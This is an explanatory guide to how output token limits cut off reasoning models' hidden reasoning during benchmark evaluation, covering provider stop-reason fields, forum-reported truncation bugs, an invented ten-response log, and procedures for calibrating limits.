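# Token limits and cut-off reasoning in the evaluation of reasoning models

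## How hidden reasoning can use up the room for an answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it replies. The working lets it check results and drop bad approaches, which raises its accuracy on mathematics, programming and other tasks with many steps. To measure that accuracy, an evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions (a benchmark) and marks each reply right or wrong. The working and the reply usually count toward the same token limit. If the working leaves too little room, the reply is cut off or empty, and scoring software normally marks it wrong. The score then depends on the limit the evaluator set as well as on the model's ability.

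### One token at a time

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a response, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one. In the simplest setting, which Verma (2026) describes in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, the software picks the token with the highest score. It appends that token to the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text. This loop normally repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of its response. The software also stops the loop if the number of tokens reaches a limit, even if the text is halfway through a calculation.

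Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates while working towards an answer. The visible answer is the reply, and normally the only part that is graded. Models with downloadable weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, write their reasoning as ordinary text between two markers, so anyone who runs them can read it. Commercial providers mostly hide it. OpenAI bills customers for reasoning tokens as output but does not return them. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, customers can get at most a summary of the reasoning, and recent models return none of it by default.

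OpenAI says hidden reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. In a sample reply printed in Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves about 36 for everything the user sees. Evaluators can't always avoid this by switching reasoning off, because Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests to disable it, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects an effort setting of "none".

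### Hard stops and soft controls

Several settings affect how much a model writes, and their names are easy to mix up. For an evaluation, the most important difference is whether a setting ends the response or only influences its length.

| Control | What it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Reasoning and visible answer of one response | Hard stop |
| Reasoning budget | Reasoning tokens only | A target in some systems, a hard stop in others |
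| Effort setting | How much the model reasons, with no fixed number of tokens | Influence only |
| Context window | Prompt, earlier conversation and new response together | Hard stop |
| Total allowance of an agent | All the steps of a task, in tokens, money or time | Depends on the product |

Most of the trouble comes from the output limit, which is part of the test set-up, not a property of the model. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens, visible tokens and some invisible formatting tokens towards this limit, and Anthropic describes its limit as a hard cap on reasoning and answer combined. A model may stop before reaching the limit. When Verma raised it for one model from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on school mathematics problems, the average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, because nearly all responses had already ended on their own within the lower limit.

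Systems differ in how strictly they enforce a reasoning budget. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls it "a target rather than a strict cap". It must normally be smaller than the output limit, to leave room for the answer, and Claude models from version 4.7 onwards no longer accept it. Google also warns that its Gemini models may overshoot or undershoot their thinking budget. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a much stricter limit. When the reasoning reaches a threshold chosen by the user, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying, in effect, that time is short and the model must give its solution now. The model then answers from whatever reasoning it has written so far. This ability emerged without specific training, after the developers had trained the model to respond both with and without reasoning.

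Asking for a token budget in the prompt is an even weaker control. When Verma asked the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to reason for 256 tokens, it used 433 on average, and when asked for 1,024, it used 735. It seems to have reasoned for roughly as long as the problems required, regardless of the budget requested.

Effort settings, such as low, medium and high, don't set a fixed number of tokens either, but Anthropic warns that a model is more likely to exhaust its output limit at high effort and above. An evaluator who raises the effort without raising the limit may therefore see the score fall, and could easily conclude that more reasoning made the model worse.

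The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything counts towards it: instructions, earlier messages, documents, tool definitions, and the new response with its reasoning. Current Claude models have windows of 200,000 or 1 million tokens, and those with the larger window can generate up to 128,000 tokens in a single request. On a short benchmark question, a response that runs too long will nearly always reach the output limit before it fills the window. The window becomes the effective limit when the prompt or conversation is long, or when someone runs a model with no output limit.

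An agent works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web search and reading what they return. Each step is usually a separate request with its own output limit, which does not limit the total. Anthropic's *Task budgets* lets a developer set a token allowance for the whole task, and the model receives a running countdown of what remains. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent that audits a code repository uses 19,000 of its 100,000 tokens over three requests. The allowance is "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it to complete an action. Other products enforce a total. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) describes a spending cap on sessions of Anthropic's agent service. A session that reaches the cap pauses with its files and conversation intact. Docker's *Budget* stops a run when it exceeds a limit on money, tokens or working time, and reports which limit it exceeded.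 An agent can therefore run out of room in the middle of a step while most of its total is unused. It can also reach the total without any single response being cut short, which an evaluator who checks only single responses would miss.

### One response under a limit of 256 tokens

Suppose an evaluator gives a reasoning model a school mathematics word problem with an output limit of 256 tokens. The model restates the question, sets up a calculation, works through it and starts to check the result. The software stops it at 256 tokens, all of them used for reasoning, so the response contains no answer. The scoring program finds no final number and marks the response wrong. In the results table, the model gets the same zero as one that finished and got the sum wrong.

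Verma's other book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes the same sequence and says it commonly happens because the evaluator copied the token limit from a set-up for models without reasoning, where it was high enough.

Verma tested Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with reasoning switched on and a total limit of 256 tokens. Every response spent all 256 tokens on reasoning and never reached an answer, but accuracy was 8.4%. The scoring rule presumably picked numbers out of the unfinished reasoning, and some happened to be right. It would be a mistake to read the 8.4% even as a low estimate of the model's mathematical ability.

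In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Qwen3-8B, at the same limit on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 grade-school word problems. With reasoning on, 98.6% of responses hit the limit and accuracy was 18.0%, even though the scoring rule favoured the model by accepting the last number in the unfinished text when there was no better candidate. The few responses that finished were all correct. With reasoning off, the model scored 87.5%, so the low score with reasoning on was due to the token limit, not to poor arithmetic. The gap between Verma's 8.4% and the 18.0% here probably has more to do with how each scorer treated unfinished text than with the model.

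### Why the old limits stopped working

Many benchmarks ask for a label, a short phrase or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Evaluators could once use the form of the answer to set a small token limit, since, as Verma notes, a single letter fits easily within a tight limit. A reasoning model generates hundreds or thousands of other tokens before that letter, so evaluators can no longer tell from the form of the answer how long the response will be.

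Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B wrote about 153 tokens on average when answering GSM8K problems with reasoning off. With reasoning on, its accuracy caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 on average. A limit of 256 tokens is therefore about 100 more than the average direct answer needs, but only about a third of what the average response with reasoning needs.

These are easy problems, and harder ones need far more tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, on four reasoning benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 62.4% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 31.9% with a limit of 2,048, which is eight times the limit in Verma's run. At the lower limit, 93.3% of all attempts ended at the limit, as did practically all attempts at problems from the American mathematics competitions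 AIME and AMC. So a limit that looks ample for one benchmark can be far too low for another, even with the same model.

The same researchers also trained versions of Qwen3-4B to reason more briefly. These versions used about 2,000 tokens per problem on average, nearly the same as the model under the 2,048-token limit, but their accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of the original 62.4%. Cutting off the model that had not been trained to reason briefly lowered its accuracy by 30 points. A score under a tight limit therefore depends heavily on how long a model usually reasons, which may have little to do with whether it can solve the problem.

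### Ability and performance within a budget

An evaluator may want to know what a model can do when it has room to finish, either to compare the abilities of models or to find out whether a model could do something dangerous. Or they may want to know what the model delivers within a fixed budget. This matters to a company that has to answer customers within seconds at a known price, because a response that never arrives is a real failure for that company.

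Nie and colleagues deliberately chose the second question, whether a system should use reasoning at all when the answer must fit under a given limit. They treat the output limit as a setting that controls delay and cost. For that purpose, 18.0% with reasoning against 87.5% without it is a good finding, and it supports switching reasoning off at 256 tokens on problems like these. But the 18.0% is worthless as an estimate of how well Qwen3-8B does school mathematics when it reasons.

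Both questions are legitimate, but it is a mistake to report the answer to one as the answer to the other. For example, an evaluator can test a model with a tight token limit and publish the result as a lack of ability. A developer can also publish the accuracy measured with a generous limit, then deploy the model with a small one, so users get far lower accuracy than the published figure.

The two questions are harder to separate when a model does not stop reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which compares a new model with several existing ones, describes small Qwen models that never ended their reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts. Without a limit, they filled the whole context window and scored close to zero, so "room to finish" had no clear meaning for them. The evaluators set a reasoning budget of 32,000 tokens, after which the software forced the models to stop reasoning.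 They call this figure arbitrary because the Qwen models' developer had not published one.

An evaluator can stop a model's reasoning and make it answer from what it has written so far. This forced answer can show whether the model failed because it reasoned badly or because it ran out of tokens. *ThinkBit* (2026), a study of heavily compressed language models, used this method on compressed versions of the small model Qwen3-1.7B with 500 competition mathematics problems. When the models had 32,000 tokens and had to finish on their own, one version scored 39.0% and another 27.8%. When the researchers stopped the reasoning after 16,000 tokens and forced an answer, the first scored 41.0% and the second 41.4%. The first version's 11-point lead had come from finishing more often. That lead still matters to a user waiting for a reply, but it is poor evidence that the first version is better at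 mathematics. Forcing an answer early can also lower a model's score. The uncompressed model scored 74.2% when forced to answer after 1,000 tokens, and 90.2% when it had 32,000 and could stop on its own.

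## Finding cut-off and empty responses in an evaluation run

A published accuracy figure doesn't show how many responses the output limit cut off. To check this later, the evaluator must have logged not just the visible text of each response but also the stop reason (the field that records why generation ended), the token counts, and any reasoning the provider returned.

With a full log, the evaluator can make five checks, starting with the easiest: count the stop reasons, compare the tokens used with the limit, count the empty visible answers, separate reasoning tokens from answer tokens, and read a sample of the responses. A short script can do the first four, but the evaluator still has to read a sample because developers have reported cases in which each of the automatic checks gives a wrong result.

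Most of those reports are anecdotes from online forums, often one person's account of a few requests. They show that a fault can happen but not how often, and providers may have fixed some of the faults since.

### What each interface counts and returns

Field names differ between providers, and between interfaces of the same provider. For example, OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, and its newer one, Responses, use different names for the output limit. People who run open-weight models themselves often use a serving engine, a program that loads the model and answers requests. One such engine is vLLM, and its *Reasoning Outputs* explains how it separates reasoning from answers.

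| Interface | Output limit | Sign that the limit ended the response | Where the reasoning shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses | `max_output_tokens` | `status` is `incomplete`, and the reason given is `max_output_tokens` | `reasoning_tokens` |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | `max_completion_tokens` | `finish_reason` is `length` | `reasoning_tokens` |
| Anthropic | `max_tokens` | `stop_reason` is `max_tokens` | `thinking_tokens` |
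| Google, Gemini | `maxOutputTokens` | `finishReason` is `MAX_TOKENS` | `thoughtsTokenCount` |
| vLLM | `max_tokens` | `finish_reason` is `length` | Text in a separate `reasoning` field |

In all five, the reasoning and the visible answer share the token limit. For example, the forum thread *Regression bug in 2.5 family* includes a request to Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 100 tokens. The model used 99 tokens beyond the prompt and returned an empty text with the stop reason `MAX_TOKENS`.

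OpenAI warns that a response can end as `incomplete` before any visible text appears. It advises new users of reasoning models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, then adjust the figure once they know what their prompts need. The API also returns `max_output_tokens` as the reason when a response fills the context window. If raising the limit doesn't reduce the number of cut-off responses, the evaluator should check whether the prompts are too long.

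With Anthropic's models, only `max_tokens` can cut a response off, not the reasoning budget (`budget_tokens`) or the effort setting. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude may skip reasoning on simple questions at medium and low effort, so a reply with no reasoning tokens is not in itself a fault.

The output token counts from OpenAI and Anthropic include reasoning. Google reports the visible output (`candidatesTokenCount`) and the reasoning separately, so the evaluator has to add the two counts before comparing the total with the limit. A script that compares only the visible count will miss every Gemini response that reached the limit while still reasoning.

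vLLM also offers a strict reasoning budget, `thinking_token_budget`, which works like the one in the Qwen3 report. A response that reaches it usually still ends normally, so its stop reason gives no sign that the engine cut the reasoning short. To find these cases, the evaluator has to compare the length of the reasoning with the budget, or search for the transition sentence if the engine inserts one.

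### Counting stop reasons

The first check is to count the stop reasons in the run, which in straightforward cases finds the problem at once. In *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, Lifan posted a full log of one reply from OpenAI's o4-mini. The model used its entire limit of 3,072 tokens on reasoning, although the effort setting was low. The visible answer was an empty string and the stop reason was `length`. The log also showed no refusal, and the content filter had rated everything safe, which rules out two other explanations for an empty reply. Lifan had seen the same problem at a limit of 2,048 tokens. Sending the request again sometimes produced an answer, so one successful test request doesn't show that the limit is high enough.

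An evaluator should count replies by the specific reason they ended early, not just by their general status. In OpenAI's Responses interface, `incomplete` covers replies that the content filter interrupted as well as those that reached the token limit.

The stop reason can also be wrong. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens* describes a developer's test that asked GPT-5 "what is cell ?" with a limit of 200 tokens. The response was a list of meanings that broke off at "Jail: A small room", but its status was `completed` and the field for details of an incomplete response was empty. Another developer repeated the test and found that GPT-5's responses were never marked as having reached the limit, whether the text broke off during the reasoning or during the answer. Responses from the smaller GPT-5-mini were marked correctly. An evaluator who relied on the status field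 would have found a truncation rate of zero for GPT-5 at any limit.

Gemini 2.5 once had a related fault. JensRoland reported in *Gemini 2.5 API bug* that it returned no stop reason when it reached the limit while reasoning, although Gemini 2.0 Flash did return one. A later reply in the thread reported a fix, but a tally of stop reasons should still have a row for missing values, and the evaluator should check those responses before assuming that they finished.

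Sometimes the developer never sees the stop reason. *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* describes occasional empty replies, with no error message, from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, used through the hosting company Groq. Lowering the reasoning effort and raising the token limit helped. The developer who wrote the post thinks reasoning used up the limit, which fits these results, but the post gives no stop reasons or token counts to confirm it. Another user pointed out that the stop reason should show whether this happened, unless software between the developer and the model fails to pass it on.

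### Comparing the tokens used with the limit

A response that used exactly as many tokens as the limit allows was almost certainly cut off, whatever its status field contains. But a test for exact matches would have missed the Gemini reply above, which was one token short of its limit, and the GPT-5 reply, which reported 180 output tokens on a limit of 200. The developer who repeated the test noticed that GPT-5's reasoning counts come in steps of 64. The GPT-5 reply reported 64 reasoning tokens, which leaves 116 for the answer. If the model used 84 reasoning tokens and the interface rounded them down to 64, the true total was 200, but that is only a guess about how the count works. It is safer to flag every response within about 64 tokens of the limit and then read the ones whose stop reason is normal.

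The reported total can also be far too high. Ben_B, in *Gpt-5.6* (2026), compared 710 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, each to a request for a single chess move. In 31 of them, the reported output was above the limit of 128,000 tokens, yet all 31 had finished normally. In the most extreme case, the reported output was 466,818 tokens for a four-character answer and only 21,064 reasoning tokens. Ben_B attributes this to the total counting the same reasoning again each time the model added a new block. Another developer received a reply with the same fault that really was cut off. It had 16,384 reasoning tokens, exactly the limit, and no answer, but its reported total was 273,250.

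So if the reported total is above the limit, it is wrong. The evaluator should then add the reasoning tokens to a token count of the visible text and compare the sum with the limit. On the evidence in the thread, the limit worked and only the reported total was wrong.

### Counting empty answers

An empty answer may appear in a log as an empty string, a null value, an empty list of parts, or a reply that contains reasoning but no message. A script that checks only for empty strings will miss the others.

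*Responses API* (2026) describes the last form. A developer tested gpt-5.2-codex, an OpenAI programming model, with small token limits, running the same prompt five times at each combination of reasoning effort and limit.

| Effort | Empty replies at 350 tokens | Empty replies at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Medium | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| High | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The difference between low and medium effort could easily be chance with so few trials. The result for high effort is less likely to be, since all ten replies were empty, against two of ten at low effort. A much shorter prompt at high effort also gave five empty replies out of five, even with 800 tokens. The developer's rule for detecting these cases is that the reply is incomplete, the reason is the output limit, and there is no message.

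The count of empty answers can't replace the truncation rate, because a response can be empty without being cut off, and a cut-off response can still contain text. That text may be half an answer, or just a short progress note, which OpenAI's recent models can write before or between stretches of reasoning. OpenAI provides labels that distinguish these notes from the final answer, and it warns that software may mistake a note for the final answer if the label is missing.

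A reply can also be empty when no limit cut it off. In *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, a developer reports a reply that ended with the normal stop reason, `STOP`, and contained reasoning but no answer. The model had used fewer than 5,000 of the 65,536 tokens allowed, and changing the reasoning level didn't help. This looks like a fault in the model or the service, and a higher limit wouldn't have helped.

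The choice of interface may also affect how many replies are empty. Several developers report that when a reasoning model reaches the limit, the Chat Completions interface withholds the partial answer, while the Responses interface returns it. One of these reports, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, describes a model that would predictably write 500 tokens but returned nothing at limits of 300, 400 or 500, and the full text once the limit was high enough. If this is right, two evaluators could test the same model at the same limit and find different shares of empty answers because they used different interfaces.

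### Separating reasoning tokens from answer tokens

For each cut-off response, the split between reasoning and answer tokens shows how far the model got. If reasoning took up the whole limit, the model never began its answer. If the response also contains answer tokens, the model had started its answer and may have needed only a few more tokens to finish.

Withheld text makes this split unreliable. The GPT-5.4 thread began with a developer's request that set the effort to "none" and the token limit to 100. The reply was empty, with 100 reasoning tokens reported. The developer concluded that the interface had ignored the effort setting. Another developer suggested that the model had been writing its answer, and that Chat Completions had withheld the unfinished text and counted it as reasoning. A similar request through the Responses API returned normal text and no reasoning tokens, which fits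 either explanation. So if an interface withholds partial answers and the log shows only reasoning tokens, the evaluator can't be sure that the model was still reasoning.

The reasoning count may also be missing or wrong. Google lets developers call Gemini through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer* shows a reply from this interface that lists 15 prompt tokens and 18 output tokens, but a total of 175. The other 142 are presumably reasoning tokens, which can only be found by subtraction. *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?* shows a reply from Google's cloud service that contains reasoning text but has a reasoning count of zero. Before relying on these fields, an evaluator can send a few hard questions and check that the counts are consistent.

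On vLLM, the split between reasoning and answer depends on the engine's parser. If reasoning is switched on and the marker that closes it is missing, the parser for Qwen3 models treats the output as cut off, puts all of the text in the reasoning field and returns no answer. If the stop reason is `length`, the limit probably did cut the response off. If the model stopped normally, the missing answer may well be in the reasoning field. An old script can also miss the reasoning, because vLLM has renamed the field from `reasoning_content` to `reasoning`.

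### Reading a sample

In the vLLM forum thread *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content*, a developer asked the small model Qwen3.5-4B where the 2020 World Series took place. The code set a limit of 3,000 tokens, and the answer field came back empty. An automated reply attributed the empty field to the parser failing to extract the answer and ruled out the token limit.

The reasoning text suggests otherwise. It repeatedly guesses and rejects the same stadiums, then breaks off after the word "Wait", leaving no answer for the parser to extract. The model had probably reached the token limit. The stop reason would have confirmed this, but the developer printed only the message. The automated reply also suggested removing the parser, which would have moved the unfinished reasoning into the answer field, where a scoring program might have picked out a stadium.

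It makes sense to start with the responses on which the checks disagree, such as those that have a normal stop reason but end close to the limit, or have an empty answer but end far below it. The evaluator should then read a random sample of the responses that look normal, including some that the scorer marked wrong. If 5% of the normal-looking responses hide a problem, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing every problem, and a sample of 50 has an 8% chance.

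### Telling a cut-off from other failures

A scoring program may give zero to all of the following, but a higher output limit helps only with the first.

| What happened | Stop reason | Tokens used | Visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit cut the response off | Names the limit, but is sometimes wrong or missing | At or near the limit | Missing, or breaks off |
| A content filter stepped in | Names the filter | Usually below the limit | Missing, or breaks off |
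| The request timed out | Missing; the log has a connection error | Often missing | Missing, or breaks off |
| The scorer failed to extract the answer | Normal | Usually below the limit | Contains a full answer, unless the answer is in another field |
| The model refused | Normal, or a special value for refusals | Below the limit, often very few | A complete statement that it won't help |
| The model abbreviated its answer | Normal | Below the limit | Ends properly but leaves out steps or items that the task required |

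Timeouts are easy to confuse with cut-offs, because both mostly affect long responses. Anthropic warns that requests with more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning can run into time limits and limits on open connections, and recommends sending them as a batch. Anthropic's API gives the reasoning token count only at the end of a streamed reply, so a broken connection leaves text in the log with no count.

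An abbreviated answer can look cut off to someone who reads only the text. Suppose a task asks for 40 steps, and the model writes ten and adds that the rest follow the same pattern. If the response stopped normally after 2,000 of the 16,000 tokens allowed, the token limit did not cut it off.

### A log of ten responses

The following log is invented. The output limit is 4,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together.

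| No. | Stop reason | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Visible text | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 1,210 | 85 | Complete answer | Finished |
| 2 | Limit | 4,000 | 0 | Empty | Cut off while reasoning |
| 3 | Normal | 2,640 | 110 | Gives "three quarters"; the scorer looked for a number | Extraction failure |
| 4 | Limit | 3,712 | 288 | Breaks off in a calculation | Cut off while answering |
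| 5 | Normal | 3,328 | 640 | Breaks off in mid-sentence | Cut off, with a wrong stop reason |
| 6 | Filter | 900 | 0 | Empty | Content filter |
| 7 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Nothing; connection error | Timeout |
| 8 | Normal | 350 | 30 | Declines to help | Refusal |
| 9 | Normal | 1,900 | 240 | Gives ten of 40 steps, then says the rest are similar | Abbreviated |
| 10 | Limit | 4,000 | 0 | Empty | Cut off while reasoning |

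The stop reasons alone identify three cut-off responses (2, 4 and 10). Response 5 is 32 tokens short of the limit, so the token check flags it, and reading it shows that it never finished. The truncation rate is therefore 4 out of 10, or 40%, compared with 30% from the stop reasons alone.

Responses 2, 6, 7 and 10 have no visible answer, so the empty-answer rate is also 40%. This counts response 7, which timed out, as empty because the scorer received nothing. The two rates match by coincidence, since only responses 2 and 10 belong to both groups. A higher limit might have produced answers in those two. It would not affect the filter in response 6, and if response 7 timed out because the model reasoned for too long, a higher limit could make timeouts more common.

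## Choosing a limit that lets the model finish

When many responses in a log are cut off, the obvious remedy is to raise the output limit. The limit needed depends on the model and the task. A few hundred tokens are enough for some combinations, while others use 65,000 tokens without producing an answer. An evaluator who wants to measure ability therefore has to find the limit by experiment before the main run.

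### Raising the limit in steps

The aim is to find the plateau, the range of limits above which a further increase hardly changes the score. Verma recommends doing this on questions set aside for the purpose. The procedure is short:

1. Draw a random sample of questions from the benchmark, or from its development set if it has one.
2. Write down in advance what counts as good enough, for example a truncation rate below 1% and an accuracy within one point of the highest measured.
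3. Run the sample at a low limit, then double the limit repeatedly, keeping the prompt, effort setting and scorer the same.
4. Plot accuracy and truncation rate against the limit on one graph.
5. Choose the lowest limit that meets both conditions, provided the next doubling changes almost nothing, and confirm it on a second sample.

The sample shouldn't be too small, because if a limit cuts off 3% of responses across the benchmark, even a sample of 100 has a 5% chance of containing no cut-off responses.

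The evaluator should also decide in advance what to do if no limit passes. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of training methods for small reasoning models, the researchers tried a limit of 2,048 tokens on 300 development questions and required 90% of the reasoning to finish. No combination of model and task met the requirement, but they used the limit anyway. In the final test on one benchmark, it cut off 25.7% of responses from a model trained with one method and 12.5% from a model trained with the other. The researchers presented the comparison as descriptive only, because it mixed answer quality with the rate of truncation.

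### A sweep on school mathematics

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems at seven output limits and changed nothing else.

| Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Accuracy is almost flat between 8 and 128 tokens, but practically every response in that range was still hitting the limit. Without the truncation rate, someone looking only at these four limits could mistake the flat curve for a plateau and conclude that the model can't do arithmetic.

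With a limit of 256 tokens, 40.8% of responses finished, but 51.55% were marked correct. At least a tenth of all responses were therefore cut off and still marked correct, either because the answer had already appeared or because the scorer happened to pick the right number from the unfinished text. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the highest score a limit allows by subtracting the truncation rate from 100%.

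Accuracy levels off at around 512 tokens. Raising the limit to 1,024 added 1.14 points, or 15 problems. That gain is unimportant for a rough estimate of the model's ability, but it could reverse the order of two models a point apart. In a second sweep with higher limits, accuracy was 93.25% at both 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096, a difference of one problem.

Reasoning was apparently switched off in these runs, because Verma's separate run with reasoning on produced no answers within 256 tokens. The same method can be used for reasoning models, but not the same 512-token limit, since this model needed a limit of 2,048 with reasoning on in the test by Nie and colleagues.

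Verma also compared individual answers at different limits, which is more informative than comparing averages. On 512 of the problems, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens turned 197 wrong answers into right ones and no right answers into wrong ones. On the full set, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed seven answers and left 99.47% the same. One of the seven went from right to wrong, and none went from wrong to right.

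The first result is expected. The software always picked the highest-scoring token, so a response under the higher limit should begin with the same text and then continue. The seven later changes are harder to attribute to the limit, because only two or three responses (0.2%) were cut off at 1,024 tokens. Some of the changes probably come from small numerical differences between runs. In another experiment, Verma found that the number of requests processed together can alter a response even when the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

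Small benchmarks need more repetition. The mathematics competition AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) repeated the same evaluation with different random seeds and found that scores on their benchmarks had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They recommend at least ten runs on a benchmark of AIME's size. With fewer runs, an evaluator could mistake a lucky run at a higher limit for an effect of the limit.

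### Using one long run

A model normally has no information about its output limit, so cutting a 5,000-token response at 2,000 tokens gives roughly the same result as running the model with a 2,000-token limit. An evaluator can therefore save time by running the sample once at a high limit and working out the results for lower limits from the log. This works even if the provider hides the reasoning, because the evaluator can tell from the token count alone which responses a lower limit would have cut off.

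For *DiffAdapt* (2025), a study of ways to shorten reasoning, the researchers first ran each model with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, then set the limit for each benchmark to the length of the model's longest response. For Qwen3-4B, this was about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. Adding a margin would be safer for a new evaluation, since the longest response in a sample is probably not the longest the model will ever produce.

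A larger example comes from *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026), a study of systems that choose a model for each question. Chen ran three models 30 times each on 500 competition mathematics problems, with a limit of 65,536 tokens. Two were NVIDIA reasoning models, Nemotron Nano (9 billion parameters) and Nemotron Super (49 billion), and the third was Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason before answering. Chen then calculated how many of the reasoning models' correct answers would have been lost under lower limits.

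| Lower limit (tokens) | Correct answers lost, Nano | Correct answers lost, Super |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.64% | 7.33% |
| 16,384 | 0.51% | 1.19% |
| 32,768 | 0.01% (2 answers) | 0.03% (5 answers) |

For these models and problems, 32,768 tokens would have been plenty. At 8,192 tokens, Super's score would have fallen more than Nano's, although the two scored nearly the same when they had room to finish. As Chen points out, this kind of calculation can't show what a limit above 65,536 would have recovered. If many responses reach the limit even in the run with the high limit, the evaluator has to run them again with a higher one.

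### When to calibrate again

The result holds for one combination of model, task, prompt and effort setting. The two *DiffAdapt* figures differ by a factor of twelve for the same model, only because one set of problems was harder.

The prompt can matter nearly as much. With a 256-token limit and reasoning apparently off, Qwen3-8B scored 51.55% in Verma's sweep and 87.5% in the test by Nie and colleagues. The prompts presumably asked for different amounts of working, since Verma's responses were nearly twice as long as Nie's when the limit was higher. A limit adequate for one prompt would have cut off more than half of the responses to the other.

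Effort settings are another reason to repeat the calibration, because the same label has different effects on different models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes notes on this for users of Inspect, its evaluation software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna reason at medium effort unless the evaluator sets something else, so a limit calibrated without an effort setting is calibrated for medium effort. GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on prompts that seem easy, even at high effort. Calibrating on easy questions could therefore produce a limit of a few hundred tokens, which would be too low for hard questions.

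### What a high limit costs

Providers charge for the tokens a model generates, not for the limit, so unused tokens cost almost nothing. Verma's average response hardly grew when the limit quadrupled.

The extra compute from a high limit goes to the few responses that never stop on their own. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 responses use 2,000 tokens each and the other ten run to a limit of 64,000. Those ten responses, 1% of the total, use about a quarter of the tokens.

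They can take up even more of the time. In Chen's run of Llama-3.3-70B, the first 14,989 requests took 31 minutes and the last 11 took almost 40. Chen had also planned to test a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. It completed 4,354 requests in the first twelve minutes, then slowed to about one a minute. Chen stopped the run after three hours, with more than 10,000 requests left. Nobody inspected those responses, so it isn't certain that they were running to the limit, but two of the eight in a preliminary test did.

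An evaluator can run every question at a moderate limit first, then repeat only the cut-off responses at a higher one. The repeated responses should continue from the saved text where the software allows it. With random sampling, a fresh attempt may be shorter by chance, and starting over gives the model a second try at some questions but not others.

### Limits inherited from software

A limit usually applies even when the evaluator doesn't set one. In an early study from April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the limit for three reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks. They found that low limits reduced accuracy, most of all on problems with long solutions, and advised evaluators to set high limits.

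They also listed the settings that developers had used to test 21 reasoning models on AIME 2024. Seventeen models had a limit of 32,768 tokens, three had about 3,000, and one had no stated limit. The three models with low limits were built on Qwen2.5-Math. Hochlehnert and colleagues themselves limited models of that family to 4,096 tokens, because the models' design required it. Evaluators can't raise the limit much for such models, whatever the calibration suggests.

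Current default output limits vary widely. For Inspect, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model* describes the default only as "model specific", so two models in one evaluation may have different limits that the evaluator did not choose. Oumi, a platform for training and testing models, defaults to 1,024 new tokens. An example configuration in NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* explicitly sets the limit to 32,768 tokens, with a comment that this covers both reasoning and answer.

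Software between the evaluation program and the model can add its own limit. One class in the programming library LangChain defaults to 256 tokens. As of August 2025, the hosting company Fireworks AI applied a limit of about 2,000 tokens unless the customer raised it, even for DeepSeek R1, which could generate up to 128,000. Amazon's cloud service instead defaults to the maximum the chosen model allows, according to AWS's *maxTokens*.

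The safest check is to read the limit in the request that reached the model, because a benchmark's own configuration may override the evaluation program's default. This applies to Inspect and to lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, two other widely used evaluation programs. If the log doesn't contain the request, the evaluator can ask the model for a very long output, such as the numbers from 1 to 20,000, and see at what token count it is cut off.

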